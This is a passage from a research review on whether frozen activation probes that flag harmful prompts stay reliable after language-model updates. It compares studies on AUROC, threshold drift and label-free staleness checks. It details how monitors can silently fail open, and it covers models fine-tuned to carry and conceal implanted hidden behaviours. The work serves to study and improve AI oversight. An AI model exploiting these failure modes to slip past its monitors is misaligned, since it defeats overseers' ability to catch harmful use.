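| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
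| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 |

None of these changes is close to Duan's threshold for a big drop, and 11 of the 16 are gains. The XSTest results are less certain than they look. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is wider because the eight training sets overlap. The OR-Bench intervals come from resampling independent prompts, and none extends below −0.026.

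However, the OR-Bench probes were mediocre even before any update. Three of the four started below 0.75, so Duan's rules would have excluded them, and the Llama probe would already have counted as an operational failure.

Some topics also show larger falls than the average. When Tsatsos fixed one layer per model family, the Llama probe lost 0.019 on average after distillation, but 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Each of those topics has only 50 to 75 prompts, so these two figures may be partly noise.

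### Rotation without much loss

The probes kept their AUROC even though the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, rotated by 17° to 35°. The size of the rotation predicted the change in AUROC poorly. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 for the five largest rotations, all above 30°, but rose by 0.027 for one of the two smallest.

To test whether post-training rotates the safety direction in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from every possible way of splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median.

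Distillation rotated the safety direction slightly more than the directions from all 35 splits in three model families, and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. It rotated the prompt-length direction more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in general by about 30°, so a rotation of that size is not evidence that it has disturbed how the model handles safety.

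An updated model may separate harmful from benign inputs better than its base model, which can offset the frozen probe's loss from a rotation. On XSTest, a new probe trained on the successor always scored higher than the frozen probe had on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. In the clearest case, the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, the frozen probe rose from 0.899 to 0.926 but a new one reached 0.951, so the frozen probe captured only about half of the available improvement. Across all eight successors, the frozen probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than a new one. Comparing its score only with the base model's would miss this shortfall.

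Some kinds of training barely move the activations. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried checkpoints trained from the base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

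### Does the probe detect more than words?

A probe might keep working after an update simply because it mainly detects alarming words and the new model still represents those words in roughly the same way, even if more abstract features have changed. Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best one used sequences of three to five characters.

On XSTest, where both classes contain alarming words, this text classifier scored an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The margin for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.03, which is within the uncertainty.

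At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts, which only sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. When Tsatsos used the Alpaca instructions as the benign class, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944. The transfer results therefore show that a detector of harmful-sounding requests survives post-training, but they are weaker evidence about a detector of actual harm, because the original probes weren't especially good at distinguishing harmful requests from those that only sound harmful.

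### Two tests of the same update

Shire and Kim also found that separation barely changed. Across their 18 main comparisons of public checkpoints, the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. In the update from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the AUROC for harmful prompts rose from 0.909 to 0.913.

Das and Fioretto (2026) tested the same step in *NeuroFilter* and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their probes detect requests for information that an AI agent should not disclose to the person asking. In their main scenario, an insurance agent may ask about a patient's latest hospital visit but not the rest of the medical history. They trained a probe at each layer of the base model and applied it to the chat model. Accuracy fell at most layers but stayed high at several later ones. They saw similar results when they moved probes from Qwen2.5-7B to a coding model and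 from Qwen2.5-14B to its chat version. They advise retraining probes after fine-tuning.

The two findings may not conflict. Das and Fioretto measured accuracy, which can fall when all scores shift by the same amount, even though the AUROC stays the same. The fall in accuracy therefore can't establish their suggestion that the direction for privacy violations changed. The gap between the average scores of malicious and benign prompts also became noisier from layer to layer, which suggests that the scores did more than shift uniformly. Their experiment shows that a probe can become unreliable after a model is turned into a chat model, but it doesn't establish whether the probe lost any separation.

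### Updates that change what the probe measures

Some monitors are meant to detect what a model believes or intends, which an update may itself change. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about an invented world to implant beliefs and hidden behaviours. They either trained a LoRA adapter directly on the chat model or used a method they call grafting, in which they trained the adapter on the base model and then added the resulting weight change to the chat model.

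Nutter and colleagues trained linear truth probes on the unmodified chat model, using 1,600 true and false statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. They then froze the probes and applied them to claims that various people, companies and objects exist, some of them real, such as Marie Curie, and others fictional or made up for the study. The table gives the AUROC for separating the real ones from the rest, averaged over four implanted behaviours. In the last two rows, the models had been further trained to conceal those behaviours, either by KTO, a form of preference training, or by supervised fine-tuning.

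| Stage | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, grafted | Llama-3.3-70B, direct | Llama-3.3-70B, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| After the synthetic documents | 0.649 | 0.753 | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| After concealment by KTO | 0.751 | 0.831 | 0.804 | 0.833 |
| After concealment by supervised fine-tuning | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.817 | 0.827 |

On Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC fell more after direct training than it typically did in Duan's benchmark. Further fine-tuning then raised it above its original value, so a second update doesn't necessarily add to the damage from the first. On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC changed much less. The two models differ in both family and size, so we can't tell which explains the difference.

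The same frozen probes did much better on general statements like those in their training data. On Qwen3-14B, their AUROC fell only from 1.00 to about 0.98 after direct training. Both tests used the same weights and probes, so the loss depended on the kind of input. An operator who checked an updated monitor only on its original type of data would have missed most of the loss.

It is debatable whether the probes had gone stale, because the model's own answers changed as well. When Nutter and colleagues asked the Qwen model whether made-up things were real, the relative probability of "real" rose from about 6% to 60% after direct training. The probe may have correctly detected that the model now represented those things as real, in which case its AUROC fell because the labels still classed them as made up.

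The same ambiguity applies to monitors for deception or hidden intentions. Without an independent measure of the model's state, a falling AUROC could mean the monitor has failed or the model has changed. The ambiguity is much smaller for prompt monitors, because a request for bomb-making instructions is still harmful after an update.

### Why do the results disagree?

The experiments differ in so many ways at once that no pair of them makes a clean comparison.

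| Study | Update | Token positions | Layers | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | LoRA and QLoRA on chat models | Last token | Six fixed layers | Median −0.037 to −0.057 |
| Tsatsos | Base model to distilled or chat model | Average of last eight | Chosen on training data | −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest |
| Shire and Kim | Public releases and post-training steps | Average over prompt | Chosen on held-out data | −0.006 to +0.005 |
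| Shire and Kim | LoRA on Mistral-7B base model | Average over prompt | Chosen on held-out data | Median −0.009 |
| Nutter and colleagues | LoRA on synthetic documents, direct | Last token | Layers at least 40% deep | −0.20 (Qwen), −0.02 (Llama) |

Duan put all four monitors through the same updates, so the difference between them must come from the task, its dataset or the starting AUROC. The task doesn't explain why the studies disagree, because Duan's harmfulness monitor and eleven of Shire and Kim's comparisons used the same dataset, WildGuardMix. On that dataset, at least half of Duan's cells had a big drop after fine-tuning, while the largest change Shire and Kim saw was 0.005.

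Duan and Tsatsos broadly agree that probes hold up well on XSTest. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that probe performance on XSTest fell by an average of 0.051 to 0.097 after LoRA training on refusals.

**Starting AUROC** affects how many large drops a study counts, but it doesn't explain why Tsatsos found fewer than Duan. Tsatsos's probes started between 0.878 and 0.931 on XSTest, below the median of 0.946 for Duan's harmfulness monitor. The same proportional loss of separation would therefore have produced a larger fall in AUROC for Tsatsos's probes.

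Layer choice probably accounts for some of the gap between Duan's results and those of the other two studies. Duan counted every probe at six fixed layers, including some that an operator would never deploy, whereas Shire and Kim chose a good layer first, as did Tsatsos. When Shire and Kim looked beyond their chosen layers, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106, but in eight of the ten comparisons that covered many layers, the largest fall was below 0.05. Tsatsos also tested every layer with a simpler probe, which projects onto the difference between the class averages, and the worst fall was 0.030. A bad choice of layer alone is therefore unlikely to explain a big-drop rate of 43%.

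**Regularisation.** Shire and Kim came closest to isolating the effect of regularisation. In logistic regression, a smaller value of the setting C means a stronger penalty on large weights. They selected values of 0.001 and 0.003. When they used the common default of 1 instead, the worst fall across all layers rose from 0.106 to 0.157.

A plausible reason is that a weak penalty lets the probe rely on directions in which activations vary little. In line with this, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that probes based on the difference between class averages transferred best between entirely different models. But Tsatsos also used C = 1 and found almost no loss, so a weak penalty isn't enough to make a probe fragile.

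**Amount of probe training data.** Duan's probes might have been less stable than Shire and Kim's partly because each was fitted on fewer than 600 prompts, compared with 3,200. But a small training set can't be the whole explanation either, because Tsatsos used only about 400 prompts per probe, with activations of 3,584 to 5,120 components.

**Token pooling** is perhaps the most suggestive difference between the studies. Duan and Nutter and colleagues both found large losses using the last token, which Das and Fioretto also used by default. Tsatsos and Shire and Kim averaged over several tokens and found little change. In a chat-formatted prompt, the last token comes just before the reply, and fine-tuning trains the model to reply differently, so activations there may shift more than those in the middle of the prompt. Averaging may also cancel out shifts that differ from token to token.

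A little direct evidence suggests that position matters. In twelve cells where Duan compared probes on the prompt with probes on the response, the AUROC fell by 0.030 on the prompt and 0.082 on the response. Shire and Kim repeated some of their comparisons at the last position of the chat-formatted prompt, and one probe lost 0.048, far more than any had lost with averaging. However, they also chose a new layer and a new C for that run, and the update, from the OLMo-2 base model to its supervised successor, changed the prompt format, so the effect of pooling remains a conjecture.

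**Starting model and fine-tuning data.** Duan made narrow changes to finished chat models. Tsatsos followed base models through broad post-training, which also made harmful and benign inputs easier to separate. A finished chat model may have less room for that improvement, so nothing would offset the rotation. But Shire and Kim's probes lost almost no performance across updates that included five further post-training steps, most of them on models that already followed instructions, and four new releases of chat models.

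The LoRA adapters that Shire and Kim trained on Mistral-7B are the closest match to Duan's updates. Both studies used rank 16, so rank can't explain why the median loss was four times as large in Duan's benchmark. Nutter and colleagues also found that rank mattered little. When they raised it to 128 and then 256 for one implanted behaviour on Qwen3-14B, the truth probe's AUROC on general statements in chat format was 0.823 and 0.813, compared with 0.827 to 0.842 for three runs of the standard recipe. Shire and Kim call the gap between their LoRA results and Duan's unexplained, since the base model, the monitoring data and the amount of fine-tuning all differ.

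A fairly small experiment could settle much of this. It would use Duan's eight adapters with the same prompts, layers and penalty, and train one set of probes on the last token's activations and another on activations averaged over the prompt. If the averaged probes kept their AUROC, operators could avoid much of the damage by changing how they pool tokens. If their AUROC still fell, the cause would more likely lie in the models or the fine-tuning data.

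## Can the alarm threshold fail while the separation survives?

The alarm threshold can fail while the separation survives, and in public models it often does. Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate of an unchanged threshold before and after 16 public model updates. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Duan did not report this rate for the updated model.

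### How to measure a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim fitted each monitor on the older of two public checkpoints and applied it unchanged to the newer one. They ran two of the updates on two datasets, which gives 18 cases.

Because a 1% threshold depends on so few scores, Shire and Kim split their benign prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. For each split, they divided the false-positive rate after the update by the rate before it, using the same test prompts and threshold for both. The main result for each case is the average of these ratios, where 1 means no change.

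Shire and Kim say a monitor "fails closed" if the ratio is at least 2, because it now flags many benign prompts that it used to pass. It "fails open" if the ratio is 0.5 or less, because it has become more permissive than its operator intended. They chose these cut-offs after seeing their first scores, so the ratios are more informative than the counts of failures.

For comparison, in one of Gao's tests on an unchanged model, a threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate produced a rate of 11.4% on new requests. The ratio of 1.14 is well within the two-fold limits.

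### The 18 cases

The first phase covers seven updates of base models, six of them to the developer's chat version. It uses Aegis 2.0, a public dataset of labelled prompts, and in two cases WildGuardMix. The second phase covers four new releases of chat models and five post-training steps, three from OLMo-2 and two from Tulu-3, an openly documented post-training of Llama-3.1-8B. It uses only WildGuardMix.

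| Update | Ratio of false-positive rates, 1% target | Ratio, 5% target | True-positive rate at the 1% threshold | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase** | | | | |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct v0.1, Aegis | 17.38 | 5.17 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct v0.1, WildGuardMix | 9.52 | 3.48 | 71.3% → 89.4% | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B to chat | 6.78 | 2.96 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.001 |
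| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.22 | 1.80 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B to Instruct | 3.15 | 2.11 | 38.0% → 57.0% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Instruct, Aegis | 2.40 | 1.78 | 42.0% → 54.1% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Instruct | 2.15 | 1.83 | 41.1% → 53.5% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Instruct, WildGuardMix | 2.08 | 1.56 | 69.6% → 79.8% | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Instruct | 1.58 | 1.23 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.004 |
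| **Second phase** | | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B base to supervised stage | 5.87 | 3.70 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.003 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.25 | 1.64 | 77.3% → 83.9% | −0.001 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 1.18 | 73.2% → 74.1% | −0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B preference stage to final | 1.06 | 1.05 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B supervised to preference stage | 1.05 | 1.01 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.000 |
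| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 0.70 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.004 |
| Tulu-3-8B preference stage to final | 0.91 | 0.90 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.000 |
| Tulu-3-8B supervised to preference stage | 0.78 | 0.63 | 82.5% → 77.8% | −0.001 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.004 |

At the 1% target, the monitor failed closed in eight of the nine first-phase cases. In the second phase, it failed closed in two cases, failed open in one, and stayed within the limits in six. Four of the ten fail-closed results are borderline. All four are Llama updates with ratios between 2.08 and 2.40, and for each, the range of ratios across the 1,000 splits includes 2.

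By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 monitors is stale. The size of the AUROC change also poorly predicted the size of the threshold problem. Across all 156 first-phase combinations of update, dataset and layer, the correlation between the two sizes was 0.37, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.67.

The result doesn't depend on the probe being linear. When Shire and Kim used a small neural network as the probe in the nine first-phase cases, it failed closed in seven, and its ratio was always within a factor of 1.5 of the linear probe's. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning produces the same pattern. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that frozen probes kept AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995 after such fine-tuning, but accuracy at the old threshold was at most 60% in 49 of 72 tests.

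### Two Mistral updates that failed in opposite directions

The largest rise came from turning the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model into a chat model. On Aegis, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, a ratio of about 15. The table gives 17.38 because it averages the ratios from the separate splits. If benign scores followed a normal distribution, this increase would correspond to their scores rising by about 1.3 standard deviations.

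The share of harmful prompts flagged also doubled, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because harmful and benign prompts both scored higher after the update. This had much the same effect as lowering the threshold, and the monitor was no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. If 1% of all prompts were harmful, about 28% of the alarms would have been correct before the update and only 5% after it. A team that reviews alarms by hand would have about eleven times as many to read.

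The next chat release, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, had the opposite effect on a monitor fitted to v0.1. The monitor flagged about 60 of every 6,000 benign prompts before the update and about three after it. Its detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

This failure would be easy to miss, as in the worked example of a downward shift. If we again assume that 1% of prompts are harmful, the number of alarms falls by three quarters and the share that are correct rises from 43% to 87%, so the monitor would seem to have improved. The operator would discover the missed prompts only by running known harmful prompts through the new model or by noticing and investigating the drop in alarms.

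### Why did the first phase fail more often?

The obvious explanation is that turning a base model into a chat model changes it more than later updates do. The OLMo-2 ratios fit this well, at 5.87 for the step from the base model to the supervised stage, then 1.05 and 1.06 for the next two steps. The explanation also matches OLMo 3, where Heidari and colleagues found that the probe direction turned mainly during supervised fine-tuning.

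*The base case* (2026), an anonymous submission to ACL Rolling Review, supports the same explanation. According to Shire and Kim, it follows probes across the base and post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, and across fine-tunes of the final checkpoints. Each probe's threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate on the checkpoint where the probe was trained. Rankings stayed intact while the threshold drifted, and updates to a post-trained model shifted it less than updates to a base model did.

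Shire and Kim's data can't establish this explanation, because the prompt format and the tokens they averaged over changed along with the kind of update. In the first phase, they gave both models the raw prompt and averaged activations over all its tokens. In the second, they used each chat model's template and averaged over only the user's message. Operators normally serve chat models through a template, so the second phase is probably closer to real use.

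In three of the second phase's updates, the template around the user's message changed along with the weights. Two of these updates, the first OLMo-2 step and the Llama release, are the phase's only fail-closed cases, and the template change could account for part of either result.

The choice of token position can reverse the direction of failure. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes on the last token of the templated prompt, the ratio fell from 2.25 to 0.495 for the Llama release, from 1.03 to 0.24 for the Qwen release, and from 5.87 to 0.53 for the first OLMo-2 step. It stayed very low for the Mistral release, at 0.045. Three of the nine monitors now failed open and none failed closed. These probes also used newly chosen layers and penalties, so token position may not be the only cause. Still, the main table shows only one fail-open case, and these results make it risky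 to conclude from that table that updates mostly cause false alarms.

**Model configuration.** Five of the 16 updates also changed the model's configuration. For instance, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 encodes token positions differently from v0.1 and drops a limit on how far back attention reaches. In an additional comparison, the Mistral-7B base model's update from v0.1 to v0.2 made the same two changes and had a ratio of 1.01 at the chosen layer, which suggests that a threshold can still work after such changes. This evidence is weak because the weights, prompts and probe all differed from those in the chat-model case.

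Shire and Kim used a written rule to choose the second-phase updates before they had any scores for them, but no record of such a rule remains for the first phase. The nine first-phase cases also aren't independent, since two of them repeat an update on a second dataset and three involve the Llama-3-8B base model. The "eight out of nine" result therefore can't be used to estimate how often base-model updates make a threshold fail.

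Different hardware is unlikely to have caused the failures, because changing the GPU had almost no effect in the control described earlier. However, that control covered only Mistral-7B, and the records of which GPU produced the activations are incomplete for four of the 18 cases, including the one with the largest rise.

All of these models are open-weight and have at most 9 billion parameters. None of the 16 updates is a quantisation, so they do not show whether a fixed threshold still works on quantised models, for which the AUROC results in the previous section were reassuring. The nearest evidence is on pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Shire and Kim report that another anonymous submission, *Frozen input-harm probes under compression* (2026), found that a probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after two of every four weights were removed.

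### Is a 5% target safer?

With a 5% target, five of the 18 monitors failed closed, compared with ten at 1%. The Mistral chat release still failed open, and the other 12 stayed within the limits. The five monitors that failed closed only at the 1% target had ratios of 2.08 to 3.22 at that target and 1.56 to 1.83 at 5%.

A looser threshold tends to give a smaller ratio, as in the worked example of a shift, but it can still add more false alarms. When Llama-3.1-8B became a chat model, the ratio was 2.15 at the 1% target and 1.83 at the 5% target, which means roughly 1.2 and 4.2 additional false alarms per hundred benign prompts.

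Shire and Kim also tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by more after an update than it already had on the old model because of sampling error. By this test, two of the seven Aegis updates, Mistral and Gemma-2, did detectable damage at a 1% target, and six did at 5%. One reason is that a 5% threshold set on 1,000 prompts has about fifty benign scores above it, compared with ten at 1%, so sampling noise is less likely to hide a real change. Shire and Kim found that the lower noise explains only part of the difference, and they say they don't know what explains the rest. Operators should therefore test a monitor at the target rate they use rather than assume that a looser target protects it.

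### False alarms on prompts that only sound harmful

Shire and Kim also applied the frozen monitors to XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which resemble harmful requests but are harmless, such as asking how to kill a Python process. In the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the ordinary false-alarm rate hardly changed, at 1.17 times its previous value, but the monitor flagged 2.18 times as many XSTest prompts. From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the corresponding ratios were 1.03 and 2.42, though the default system prompt also changed. An operator who measured only the overall false-alarm rate would have passed both monitors, though users asking harmless questions like those in XSTest might have been flagged more often.

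The first Mistral update again had the largest increase, with a ratio of 13.5 at the chosen layer. At layer 16, the share of XSTest prompts flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0% for safe prompts and from 41.7% to 90.1% for unsafe ones, so the monitor was flagging more prompts with alarming words, whether or not they were safe.

After the Mistral chat release on which the monitor failed open, it flagged only about a quarter as many safe XSTest prompts as before, and the share of unsafe prompts it flagged fell from 47.3% to 16.1%. By contrast, the flag rate on safe prompts stayed within 15% of its old value after the four later OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 steps.

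Tsatsos also found more false alarms of this kind on distilled models. Those probes used the default threshold, a predicted probability of one half, which wasn't chosen to give a particular false-positive rate. The increase therefore shows a shift, but not how far the false-positive rate would have moved from its target if the threshold had been set for one.

### Does the fine-tuning data matter?

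Public releases change many things at once, so it is hard to tell what moved the threshold. Shire and Kim therefore ran a more controlled experiment on the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model. They trained LoRA adapters for 25, 100 and 400 steps on Alpaca and on two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless, keeping the rank and learning rate fixed.

The safety data, PKU-SafeRLHF, moved the false-positive rate much further than Alpaca did. Averaged over layers, the rate was off target by a typical factor of about 1.6 with Alpaca and 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF after 25 steps, and about 1.4 and 4.6 after 100 steps. On the logarithmic scale Shire and Kim use to compare these factors, the PKU-SafeRLHF error was 5.5 to 5.8 times the Alpaca error at every number of steps. At the worst layer after 25 steps, the PKU-SafeRLHF monitor flagged 21 times its target share of benign prompts.

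The multiple of five may understate the contrast. With a threshold set on 1,000 prompts and tested on 2,000, sampling error alone would typically produce a factor of roughly 1.4, so the Alpaca adapters may have hardly moved the threshold.

The likely reason is that training on PKU-SafeRLHF moved the average benign activation much further along the probe direction than training on Alpaca did, and moved it towards the harmful side. Training on safety data may lead a model to represent more prompts as suspicious, although Shire and Kim offer this only as an interpretation.

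For all three datasets, the error was largest after 25 steps of fine-tuning, although Shire and Kim had predicted that it would grow, or at least not shrink, from 25 to 400 steps. The activations had also moved furthest at 25 steps. A short fine-tune is therefore not necessarily safe for a monitor.

The HH-harmless results need more caution because the training data contained some of the evaluation prompts. Shire and Kim had removed training conversations that opened with an evaluation prompt, but other evaluation prompts appeared later in the conversations. By step 400, the adapter had trained on 763 of their stored prompts, including about 8% of the benign ones used to set and test the threshold. After Shire and Kim dropped the affected prompts from the evaluation, the errors were still clearly larger than Alpaca's. They still treat PKU-SafeRLHF, which had no exact overlap, as the clean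 comparison.

At the layer chosen for the monitor, none of the nine adapters made it stale by Duan's criteria. The 25-step HH-harmless adapter came close in one analysis, where the AUROC fell by 0.047, just short of the 0.05 that counts as a big drop. The experiment used one base model and only one training run for each dataset and number of steps, so it can't show how much the results would vary with another random seed.

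### How well does the two-moment formula explain the changes?

The two-moment formula estimates the change in the false-positive rate by shifting and stretching the old benign scores. In the first phase, its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 88.5% of the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer.

Shire and Kim had already seen those results when they assessed the formula, so the second phase was the fairer test. Before they had any scores for it, they made three predictions about 63 combinations of update and layer, and all three held:

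- The formula would be within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of them. It was in 90.5%.
- It would do better than a formula that only shifts the scores. That one managed 73.0%.
- Larger predicted changes would go with proportionally larger real ones. The slope between their logarithms was 0.91, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.29 that includes the ideal value of 1.

The 90.5% overstates how well the two-moment formula works, because in 41 of the 63 combinations the false-positive rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and a formula that predicted no change would have got those right. In the 22 where the rate moved further, the two-moment formula was close enough in 77.3% and the shift alone in 40.9%. In the first phase, the rate moved that far in 120 combinations, and the corresponding figures were 85.8% and 26.7%. So real updates change the spread of the scores as well as shifting them,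 and an explanation that leaves out the spread misses most of the larger changes.

Other kinds of probe may behave more simply. Shire and Kim cite another anonymous submission, *Rankings survive, scales drift* (2026), on probes that predict when a model that reads both images and text will make a mistake. Post-training mostly shifted all of those probes' scores by the same amount.

The formula did worse when Shire and Kim artificially shifted the updated models' scores by up to three standard deviations in either direction. They had predicted that it would be within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of these tests, but it was in only 65.6%. Every miss involved a downward shift, the direction that makes a monitor fail open. After a large downward shift, hardly any benign prompts still reach the threshold, so the false-positive rate depends on a few extreme scores that a mean and a standard deviation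 describe badly. Shire and Kim suspected that the unusually high benign scores noted earlier caused the misses, but their tests didn't support this as the full explanation.

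## How can an operator tell that a monitor has gone stale?

The simplest and most useful check is to run the stored calibration prompts through the updated model and count how many now reach the threshold. This needs no new labels and finds most large changes in the false-positive rate. It doesn't show whether the monitor still catches harmful prompts, because testing that requires labelled examples. If the scores have moved, it also doesn't show whether the monitor has broken or the model has become less safe.

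### Seven checks compared

Shire and Kim compared several checks on the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase of their study. They counted a monitor as damaged if its false-positive rate at the old threshold had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. On average, about 103 of the 156 met this definition. They measured the damage on benign prompts that the label-free checks did not use.

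In the table, sensitivity is the share of damaged monitors that a check flagged, and specificity is the share of undamaged ones that it cleared.

| Check | What it needs | Sensitivity | Specificity | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | Labelled harmful and benign prompts | 1.9% | 100% | Shifts common to both classes |
| Recount of flags | Calibration prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% | Changes in harmful scores alone |
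| Estimated rate | Calibration prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% | Changes in harmful scores alone, or in the shape of the benign tail |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test | Calibration prompts | 96.6% | 54.3% | Changes confined to the highest scores |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | Calibration prompts | 47.9% | Above 89.8% | About half the damage, at the cut-offs used |
| Representation similarity (CKA) | Any prompts, run through both models | Not scored | Not scored | Anything specific to the probe or threshold |
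| Canary prompts | Secret, labelled harmful prompts | Not scored | Not scored | Kinds of harm without canaries, and false alarms |

The AUROC rule, which flags any monitor with a big drop or an operational failure by Duan's criteria, flagged only two of the 156. This comparison puts the rule at a disadvantage, because Shire and Kim defined damage by the false-positive rate. If an update lowers detection but doesn't change benign scores, as in the earlier rotation example, every check that uses only benign prompts would pass the monitor, but the AUROC rule might flag it.

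**The estimated rate.** A recount uses only the few benign prompts near the threshold. The estimated-rate check uses the mean and standard deviation of all the calibration scores, μ₀ and σ₀ on the old model and μ₁ and σ₁ on the new one. It treats both sets of scores as normal and compares their tails above the threshold T:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Shire and Kim average G over five probes trained on different subsets of the data and raise an alarm if the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the old scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, T is 2.326, and the update moves the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.1. The tail above T grows from 1% to 3.3%, so G is 3.3 and the check raises an alarm.

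Most of its errors came from borderline cases. It flagged practically every damaged layer in the Mistral and Gemma updates, where the false-positive rate had risen most. Qwen2.5 had few damaged layers, and it caught only about one in three. The layers that matter most to an operator are the ones Shire and Kim had chosen for the monitors, and its sensitivity there was 86.0%.

On the LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, the check detected 95.9% of the damage with a specificity of 98.8%, while the AUROC rule detected 4.3%. When Shire and Kim shifted the scores artificially, the check's sensitivity was still 95.1%, but its specificity fell to 56.8%. At least 80% of the false alarms came from downward shifts. A recount gave fewer false alarms on those shifts, so an operator who gets a low estimate should count the flags before acting on it.

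The **KS test** measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new benign scores. It detected slightly more of the damage than the estimated rate did, but it also raised an alarm for almost half of the undamaged monitors. A rough calculation shows how a small shift can trigger such an alarm. With 1,000 scores from each model, a KS test at the 5% significance level detects a gap of about 0.06. If the scores are normal, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations produces that gap but raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%. The test can also miss a larger change in the false-positive rate. If ten more prompts cross the threshold and nothing else changes, the rate doubles, but the gap is only 0.01, which is too small for the test to detect.

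False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when damage is rarer than in this sample. If one monitor in ten were damaged, about half of the estimated-rate check's alarms would be correct, compared with 19% of the KS test's.

**Average thresholded confidence (ATC)** estimates a classifier's accuracy without new labels. The general method finds a confidence level such that the share of old examples above it equals the classifier's known accuracy, then uses the share of new examples above that level as the estimate. Shire and Kim adapted it to the operating point. It missed half of the damage at their cut-offs, but it ranked the monitors slightly better than the estimated rate did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), so different cut-offs might make it a good check.

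Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two models' activations are on the same prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least 0.993 at every layer examined, yet the false-positive rate at the monitor's layer more than tripled. CKA subtracts each model's average activation before comparing the two, so it doesn't change when an update adds the same vector to every activation. It also doesn't change when an update rotates the whole activation space. Either change can ruin a frozen monitor, so a high CKA is weak evidence that a monitor still works.

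**Live alarm rates.** An operator might also hope to notice damage from the share of live traffic that the monitor flags. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, that rate is

alarm rate = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × true-positive rate

With 1% harmful traffic, a 1% false-positive rate and a 40% true-positive rate, the monitor flags 1.39% of traffic. If the false-positive rate doubles, it flags 2.38%. It would flag about the same share if the monitor stayed the same and harmful traffic grew from 1% to 3.5%, so the operator can't identify the cause from the flag rate alone. Stored benign prompts avoid this problem because the operator knows that none of them is harmful.

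### How many benign prompts does a recount need?

If an operator scores n fresh benign prompts and the false-positive rate is p, the number of flags averages np, with a standard deviation of about √(np). For 1,000 prompts, that is 10 ± 3 flags at a 1% rate and 20 ± 4 if the rate has doubled. An operator who treats 15 or more flags as a sign that the monitor has degraded would raise a false alarm about 8% of the time and miss a doubling about 10% of the time.

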